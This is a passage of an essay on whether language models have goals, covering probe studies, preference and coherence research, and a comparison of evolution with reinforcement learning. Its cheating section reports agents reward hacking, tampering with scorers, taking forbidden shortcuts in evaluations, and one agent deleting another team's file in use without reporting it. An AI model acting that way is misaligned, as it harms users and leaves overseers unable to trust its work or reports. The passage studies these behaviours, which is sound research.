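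Averaged over all wall densities, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, compared with 66.6% in the mazes. Limited ability could explain these drops as easily as weak pursuit of the goal, so the researchers also changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. A system that had only learned to drift right would have failed on half of the mirrored grids.

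Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

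Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it learned from text about games. The prompt's explanation of the key symbol may also have implied that keys mattered. In either case, assuming that the model aimed for the goal square predicts nearly everything it did on these grids, but a small, regular part of its behaviour served no goal that the task gave it.

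### Looking for a map and a plan

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's activity. One probe took the activity at the end of the prompt and a cell's coordinates, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor. It was right for around 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% on those grids, so this map does not have the linear form that Shai and colleagues found for beliefs in small transformers.

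The map was blurred. The probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Its top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. The map showed walls less clearly than the agent or the goal.

An imprecise map of the grid could explain some of the model's bad moves, because a move can be optimal on that map but wrong on the true grid. The researchers therefore worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map.

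That second figure probably overstates the case. The model has only four possible moves, and on an open floor two are often equally good, so some mistakes will match even an imprecise map by chance. The match was highest, at 88.4%, on grids with few walls, where chance should help most. At every grid size, the model's moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model used.

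Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Routes contain straight stretches, so a probe that had learned to repeat moves would also beat random guessing. The comparison between the two stages is still informative, because the probes became more accurate on the next move after the reasoning but less accurate on the map (60%, down from 75%) and on sequences of five or more moves.

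It is less clear whether the model uses the information the probes found. The researchers replaced its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect on the moves. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about the map and the next few moves, but not that this information plays the causal role a latent state needs.

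### Separating willingness from ability

On the grid, a poor route might come from weak pursuit of the goal or from poor navigation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

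The researchers' tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In one task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate a single block's height when it has nothing else to do. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately.

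A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.6. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 16.6 would score 1 for the same towers.

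In other tasks, the goal was two towers of nearly equal height. In some, the model had to build the towers itself while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted Wikipedia passages as a distraction. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it.

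The shortfall was easiest to see in the measuring, where every model measured each block fewer times when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

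The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and broadly also on a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This supports treating goal-directedness as a property of the weights and not just of one conversation. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores themselves are out of date.

Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to write short outputs and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that trained objective efficiently. The score can't distinguish this from carelessness. The score also depends on the assumption that a small task demands less motivation than a large one, which is plausible but hard to check.

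### Preferences over states of the world

The blocks and grids came with goals attached. To look for objectives that nobody put in the prompt, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility with an average μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

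P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79% of the time.

Unlike constructing a utility function for an arbitrary policy, this test could have failed, because the fitted utilities had to predict choices between pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. Each outcome was given two numbers, one for how good it is and one for how much that value varies. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility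 more than 60% of the time.

The researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the value of saving N people from each country, then calculated the numbers at which two countries' curves had equal value. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same fitted value as one Japanese life.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) checked this result by having GPT-4o rate its preferences between pairs of the same 11 countries on a scale. When the scale had no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it for every pair. The forced choices may therefore show how the model breaks ties more than what it values. However, developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer, and a consistent tie-break could matter in a situation that forces a choice.

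In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never become less likely to pick an outcome as it improves. On average, only 59.5% of the curves tracking the models' choices across the seven versions passed this test, even though the models ranked those versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time.

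A curve fails the test if it dips from 50% to 48%, even if the rest of it rises steeply, and most curves did rise overall. But a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were unusually flat, so part of its apparent coherence may be indifference to the changes. The results suggest that models have a rough ordering of outcomes that is inconsistent in its details, particularly on subjects such as religion and personal freedom.

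### One ordering or several

Some of the inconsistency may come from mixing several consistent orderings. Suppose a model follows one of these at random, each a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Suppose a language model answers each question using one of three orderings, picked at random with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Two times out of three, it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A just as often. Each ordering is coherent, but the totals form a cycle, as can happen when a group of people votes.

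*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven models with downloadable weights. In one set of questions, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid study, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ordering could not explain the overall pattern of such choices. The mixture of orderings that best fit the answers to these dilemmas was equivalent to about 3.9 equally common orderings for GPT-OSS-20B, but only one for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

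Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a parliament of perspectives instead of a single agent, which would fit Andreas's account well. But a mixture of orderings was also needed to explain several models' answers about which of two cities has the larger population, a question with one correct ordering that doesn't involve values. The mixture may therefore partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. The researchers also asked each question separately, so the study doesn't show whether a model would keep to one ordering within a single conversation. If it did, the conversation would be a better candidate for an agent with preferences than the model's weights.

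### Whether preferences motivate anything

People's preferences usually affect how hard they work as well as what they answer in a survey. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models for this effect. Utilities fitted with Mazeika's method predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, as if for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome near the top of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome near the bottom. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

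| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, not a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort, not leaving this out | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, not "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, not no outcome at all | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. A plain request for effort had a large effect, so the models had room to improve and the judges could tell good work from bad. In the last row, a promised outcome did affect the work, but it was one that developers have probably trained models to avoid.

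These results count against treating the fitted utilities as goals that the models pursue across situations. They fit better with an objective of carrying out the user's request within trained limits. The models could still have preferences that they don't act on in this kind of work, just as a conscientious translator might have favourite charities yet translate equally well for all of them. But a preference that affects only questionnaire answers does little to help an observer predict behaviour, which was the reason for attributing one.

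### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to look for an unintended objective is to study a model's mistakes. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a confused one should go wrong differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by asking a model the same question many times and dividing its error into two parts:

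error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers add up both over all the questions before dividing. A score of 0 means the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

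The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about matters such as a model's wish to survive. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length, the longer half had much higher error incoherence but similar accuracy.

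The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the results were noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent cannot average over repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

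Critics objected that the score ignores how often a model fails. One gave the example of a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would score as almost completely incoherent. The problem is easy to see with a single software test that a model passes with probability p. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the parts are

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

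error = 1 − p

so error incoherence is simply p. A model that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99, and one that always fails scores 0. Over many tests the score becomes more useful. A model that always fails the same tenth of the tests scores 0, while one that fails every test a tenth of the time scores 0.9, although both fail equally often.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the description of the nearly perfect model but replied that such a model would be in a much better position than one with the opposite balance. He argued that any goal it pursued without being trained to would tend to change between runs and over time, so the harm would be less likely to add up. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a bad goal. Hägele and colleagues also revised their summary of the work to refer to incoherence in errors and to stress that this differs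 from the error rate.

The reply is reasonable about many copies of a model working over a long period, but it again matters whether the agent is the model's weights or a single conversation. Because the score compares separate runs, a model that adopted a different wrong goal in each conversation, and pursued it competently to the end, would have high variance. Its weights would look incoherent even though each conversation was a coherent agent. Errors were found to vary more in longer runs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because competent pursuit of different goals would also drive runs further apart over time.

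### Cheating on assigned tasks

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They thought the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but expect it to dominate when developers specify the objective badly. The second gap is easiest to observe when an agent "reward hacks", taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job.

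The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and the testers repeat each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

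The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tasks, a model must find a hidden string by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

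In these scenarios, an observer would do better to predict that Gemini 3.8 Flash will cheat than that it will work honestly, while the stated task predicts GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour very well. But Gray Swan's rates combine tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Tampering suggests that the score is the objective, whereas crossing a boundary to finish a job may come from pursuing the stated task too single-mindedly.

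One of the scenarios is hard to classify. An agent had to free up space in a file store that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion achieved the stated task, read literally, and would have satisfied a scorer that checked only the free space, but it was not what the user wanted. Frankish's chat game explains the case poorly, since the agent changed something outside the conversation.

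A low rate of cheating is ambiguous too. If developers penalised cheating during training, these tests can't distinguish a model that pursues the stated task from one that pursues the training reward, because both would work honestly. A model might also cheat less because it recognises a test, or because it misses a shortcut that a more capable model would find. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the worry that cheating on minor tasks predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. That may well be right, but it assumes that the same objective would guide the model in both situations. Bellot and colleagues showed that past behaviour alone can fail to settle whether it would.

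A model that cheats need not be seeking reward either. Models normally receive no reward once training is over. Training may have strengthened certain shortcuts because they scored well, and the model may now repeat them out of something like habit, much as GPT-OSS-20B drifted towards useless keys. An experimenter could test this by changing what the scorer checks and telling the agent about the change. If the agent switches to whatever shortcut now scores well, the score is the best predictor of its behaviour. If it keeps using the old shortcut after that stops scoring well, neither the stated task nor the score explains its behaviour, and what training reinforced is the better explanation.

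## Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

A habit that training has reinforced resembles an instinct, which persists because it helped an animal's ancestors reproduce. Premise 2 extends this resemblance to whole systems in that evolution shaped brains as reward-driven training shapes networks. For one very simple kind of learner, the resemblance is exact, as a few lines of arithmetic show.

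### Selection and learning as one equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how natural selection changes a population. Let xᵢ be the share of the population with trait i, fᵢ the fitness of that trait (how fast the individuals that have it multiply), and f̄ the population's average fitness. Then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A trait spreads when the individuals that have it do better than average. Suppose half of a population has a trait with a fitness of 0.8 and the other half has one with a fitness of 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the share of the better trait grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

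Now replace the population with a single learner that chooses between two options. Under a rule that the economist John Cross proposed, a learner that takes action a and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1 moves the probability of that action part of the way towards 1. It shrinks the probability of every other action b by the same fraction:

π(a) becomes π(a) + αu(1 − π(a))

π(b) becomes π(b) − αuπ(b)

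The number α sets the step size. Suppose the learner starts with a 50% chance of choosing each of two options, whose rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. Half the time it chooses the better option, which raises that option's probability by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, in units of α. The other half of the time it chooses the worse one, which lowers the better option's probability by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The expected change is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as under selection.

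The match holds for any payoffs, because the expected change is απ(a)(u(a) − ū), where ū is the learner's average payoff. This is the replicator equation with one learner's probabilities in place of a population's shares. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that as the steps get smaller, the learner's actual path, and not only its average change, converges to the path that the equation gives.

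As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the theorem, it covers any fixed, finite stretch of time. Both this limit and the small steps matter, because every payoff under Cross's rule makes the same choice likelier next time, however poor the payoff was. With α = 1, a learner that starts at 50% has about a 22% chance of taking the worse option every single time, forever. Under the replicator equation the better trait always takes over. (Real populations are less reliable than the equation, since a useful new trait can die out by bad luck while few individuals have it.)

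Selection also can't spread a trait that no individual has, because if xᵢ is zero, its rate of change is zero. Similarly, training can't directly reinforce an action that a model never samples. Exploration supplies new actions, much as mutation supplies new traits. The parallel is again exact for one version of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, where exploration adds a term to the replicator equation that works like mutation.

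These results are the best formal support for premise 2, but the same equation also describes Bayesian updating. If selection works in separate generations, a trait's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.5 if the evidence is 80% likely under that hypothesis and 40% likely under its only rival. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) builds on this identity and treats the replicator equation as a procedure for updating beliefs. The same mathematics therefore describes the spread of a gene, the formation of a habit and the weighing of evidence, even though these processes can differ in nearly every other way.

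### What happens in a network

Developers don't train neural networks with Cross's rule. A policy-gradient method instead adjusts the scores that go into the softmax, in whatever direction most increases the expected payoff. Each score then changes at the rate π(a)(u(a) − ū). In the example, the better option's score rises at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the other falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 0.2. With two options, the better one's probability changes at π(1 − π) times that rate:

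0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

This policy-gradient rate is half the rate under selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the difference to an extra factor in the policy gradient, the action's own current probability, which slows learning about actions the policy rarely takes. If the better option starts at 1% instead of 50%, its probability rises at a rate of about 0.004 under selection and about 0.00008 under the policy gradient, which is 50 times slower.

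Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect with a guessing game. One player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails, and the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The policy gradient was slow to switch to tails, and much slower when the researchers added a third option that always lost. A learning algorithm that follows the replicator equation when its steps are small adapted well in both versions.

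The natural gradient restores the match with the replicator equation. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas the plain gradient measures it by how much the scores change. With the natural gradient, the scores in the example grow at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, so the gap between them widens at 0.4 and the better option's probability rises at 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a short proof of the general result and calls the plain gradient a "warped" version of the replicator equation. In the cases it considers, both versions eventually concentrate probability on the best options, though they may divide it differently among equally good ones.

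This comparison assumes a single situation in which each option has its own adjustable score. A large network uses the same weights in every situation, so rewarding one answer also changes the network's outputs in other situations. One gene can similarly influence many traits, but the simple replicator equation leaves out those side effects too.

Learners that remember and look ahead can reach a different outcome from the one selection produces. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In one version, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.2, and the cooperator loses 0.2. In an evenly mixed population, cooperators average 0.4 and defectors 0.6, so under the replicator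 equation the cooperators' share eventually shrinks to zero. Two players who use Q-learning can instead settle into cooperation, provided they give enough weight to past experience and to future payoffs. Whether evolution resembles reinforcement learning therefore depends on the learning algorithm, even in the same game.

### Payoffs that depend on everyone else

A trait spreads only if its fitness is above the population average. Policy-gradient methods usually make a similar comparison by subtracting an average from the reward. The bigger difference between selection and training is that a trait's fitness can change as the population changes.

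*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works through a standard example. Animals compete in pairs for a resource worth 2. Two "hawks" fight, and each averages −1 once injuries are counted. A hawk that meets a "dove" takes everything, and two doves share the resource and get 1 each. Hawks spread among doves because a hawk there earns 2, but they can't take over completely because a dove among hawks earns 0, which beats −1. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both average 0.5, half of what everyone would get if all were doves.

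In rock-paper-scissors, the population may never settle. If it starts with 40% playing rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, the shares cycle endlessly while the average payoff stays at zero. A developer who plotted only the average payoff would see a flat line and might conclude that learning had finished.

A program that checks mathematical answers gives the same reward for a correct answer whatever other answers the model gives, so training against it is much closer to the example with fixed payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4. Developers usually set up training this way, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it. A program that learns chess by playing copies of itself faces opponents that improve as it does, and it can cycle through strategies for the same reason the population does.

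### Whole lives and single acts

Selection operates on whole lives and has no mechanism for picking out a single successful action and strengthening whatever produced it. A gazelle might dodge a lion and then die of an infection before it breeds, and its genes for quick turning are lost with the rest. Genes for quick turning may still spread across many gazelles, but only because they are slightly more common among the animals that reproduce.

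The simplest form of reinforcement learning isn't much better than evolution at working out which actions led to success. If a model takes a hundred steps and receives one reward at the end, training reinforces all hundred, including the bad ones. More elaborate methods estimate the value of each intermediate position, as the dopamine system seems to do, and can reinforce some steps more than others. Even the simplest version, however, computes a direction of change for every weight in the network, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they would help. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, say that gradient methods have more in common with Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms change in the direction of what they need, than with Darwin's.

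Hamidi and Deacon also look for Darwinian processes inside a single lifetime. The immune system, for example, recombines DNA more or less at random to make a huge variety of antibodies, then multiplies the ones that recognise an invader. Some theorists propose that brains similarly copy, vary and select patterns of activity, which would make learning and evolution more alike than they seem. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that this proposal is still a hypothesis.

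For most animals, nearly everything a brain learns is lost when the animal dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at a conservative two per second, while evolution makes one small change to the balance of genes. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reached the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as worth at least one generation of selection, which is hard to check, but culture would still be faster even if that assumption were wrong by a large factor.

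### How much a genome can hold

What evolution does pass on has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. (The figure of three gigabytes that sometimes comes up in these debates would be right for a file that spent a whole byte on each letter.)

A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. Using one bit to record whether each is strong or weak would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. AI models have no such bottleneck, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets everything it has learned. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 180 times as much as the human genome.

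The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections, but it can specify a great deal of wiring that follows a rule, much as one line of code can draw a grid with a million squares. Evolution could supply rules for growth and learning, reflexes, and a sense of what is pleasant or painful, but not a synapse-by-synapse record of what an animal's ancestors knew.

### What corresponds to evolution

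If the genome mostly contains rules for growing and learning, it isn't obvious which part of AI development we should compare evolution to. People who know both fields well give incompatible answers.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compares evolution with pretraining. He points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built it in. Pretraining likewise gives a network a starting point for reinforcement learning, and Karpathy calls it "crappy evolution", the version that engineers can carry out. But he stresses that the methods differ, and because developers train models to imitate documents, he thinks they are building something more like ghosts than animals.

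Patel objects that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replies that pretraining does both, since a network learning facts also develops general methods, including how to learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts hinder the network, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

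Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, starts from Patel's point and likens evolution to a search over learning algorithms, network designs and reward functions. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he matches the genome with the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime with training, and the adult's way of thinking with the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison, because engineers do its job deliberately. Byrnes predicts that they will continue to do so, arguing that automated search is best at producing programs that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them by hand, as they did all the famous ones.

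Alexander also puts AI companies in the role of evolution, but only to distinguish the outer process that shapes a system from the system's own thoughts. That distinction holds whether or not any understanding guides the outer process.

In Pope's view, ordinary training has no counterpart to evolution. Evolution produced a succession of learners, each of which started nearly from scratch, made billions of updates while evolution made one, and then died. A developer who worked this way would waste almost all of the computing power. Developers instead put most of it into one long training run, which is more like a single lifetime. Pope notes that researchers have tried two-level methods, including one that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level, and that others later got about the same results with almost none of that inner computation.

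Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks today's models lack a counterpart to the learning an animal does during its lifetime. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed, he argues that an animal never stops learning from its own experience, whereas a language model's weights stay the same however many people it talks to. He doesn't object to starting with prior knowledge, but he wants learning to continue because the world is vastly more complicated than any mind in it, so every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

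The views lead to different expectations about AI:

| View | What plays evolution's part | What plays the lifetime's part | What it leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Later training, and learning from the prompt | Learning by reward works badly without pretraining |
| Byrnes | Engineers who write the code | Training | The most general AI will run a learning algorithm that people designed, and will keep learning in use |
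| Alexander | AI companies | Training, mainly by prediction | A model's inner workings will look like neither the company's aims nor the training task |
| Pope | Nothing | One training run | AI will not repeat the sudden jump that humans made through culture |
| Sutton | Any source of prior knowledge | Learning from experience, which stops when training does | Agents that keep learning will overtake models with fixed weights |

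The newborn zebra is good evidence that evolution can build in more than a general ability to learn. It also counts against Alexander's suggestion that walking isn't worth the space in the genome, at least for an animal that lions hunt from its first day. Something like pretraining may even happen before birth. In some mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and recent experiments suggest that these help to train the visual system, although some researchers have regarded them as a by-product of development. The zebra supports Karpathy's comparison for motor skills. But none of this gives an animal anything like the facts that a model learns from the internet, so Patel's objection still holds for knowledge.

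Karpathy's own experience supports his expectation about rewards. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, starting almost from scratch. It rarely reached a reward, so it had little to learn from. Later computer-using agents succeeded by starting from a pretrained language model. This shows that a learner needs some kind of head start, which Byrnes and Sutton could accept, but not that the head start must resemble what evolution provides.

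Byrnes considers neuroscience the most relevant evidence. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his theory that the brain has a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, and a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate reflexes and rewards. If most of the detail produced by evolution is in the rewards, the steering regions should be more intricate than the learning regions. A 2023 study of the mouse brain did find a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of a learning centre. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes its details as far from validated.

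Language models don't fit Byrnes's forecast neatly. Engineers designed their training procedure, but an automated search found the methods they use to learn from a prompt. Byrnes acknowledges this in an update to his essay, but argues that learning from a prompt is the wrong type of learning for general intelligence. Patel illustrates how much it differs from learning in training with figures for Llama 3 70B, which keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training text but stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, some 35 million times as much. However, the detail from the prompt lasts only until the conversation ends.

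When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, the model may work through a problem for thousands of tokens before the training program slightly adjusts its weights. Anything else the model worked out along the way is lost, just as what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. This looks more like evolution's two levels than the training methods Pope had in mind in 2023 did. But the weights carry over a large amount of earlier learning, so each attempt starts far ahead of a newborn animal.

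Pope expects no human-style jump in AI because he thinks the human jump happened when people found a way to stop losing knowledge at death, an obstacle AI developers never faced. He allows that AI progress could still speed up suddenly for other reasons, such as AI systems taking over much of AI research. Sutton similarly expects that nobody will train each intelligent robot from scratch when they could copy an experienced one and let it keep learning, which no animal can do with its offspring.

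When Sutton's interviewer mentioned learning from the prompt and from the notes that chatbots save about their users, Sutton replied only that the weights never change. Whether they need to change depends on how much a system can achieve with stored notes and a long prompt, and we can't determine that from the comparison with evolution.

These mappings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different things that evolution produced. Evolution produced a learning method, a set of rewards, some ready-made skills and a body, while AI developers divide this work among different people and programs. Karpathy compares the skills, and Byrnes compares the learning method and the rewards. Premise 2 is therefore true of some parts of this work and false of others, so anyone who relies on it has to specify which.

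### Whether evolution has an objective

Training has an objective that engineers write down and a program computes at every step. Nothing in nature computes fitness, which biologists work out afterwards by counting the animals that survived and bred. Comparing evolution with training suggests that evolution has an objective too, which encourages the common claim that it "wants" animals to reproduce.

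When payoffs are fixed, an observer could predict a population quite well by supposing that it aims at high average fitness. Average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is 0.04 in the example with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, and stops rising only when the better trait has taken over. The same assumption fails for hawks and doves, where average payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as hawks spread from 10% of the population to 50%. It also fails in rock-paper-scissors, where average payoff stays constant while the population keeps changing.

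Hamidi and Deacon emphasise that evolution is not directed towards an end. In their account, an organism only has to meet one minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, and lineages have done so in very different ways. No process scored an eagle's flight, sight and hearing separately, even though the eagle looks as though someone had optimised each of them. This account usefully corrects the picture of evolution as an engineer, but a minimal criterion alone understates selection. If two animals both survive and one leaves six young while the other leaves two, the first animal's genes become more common.

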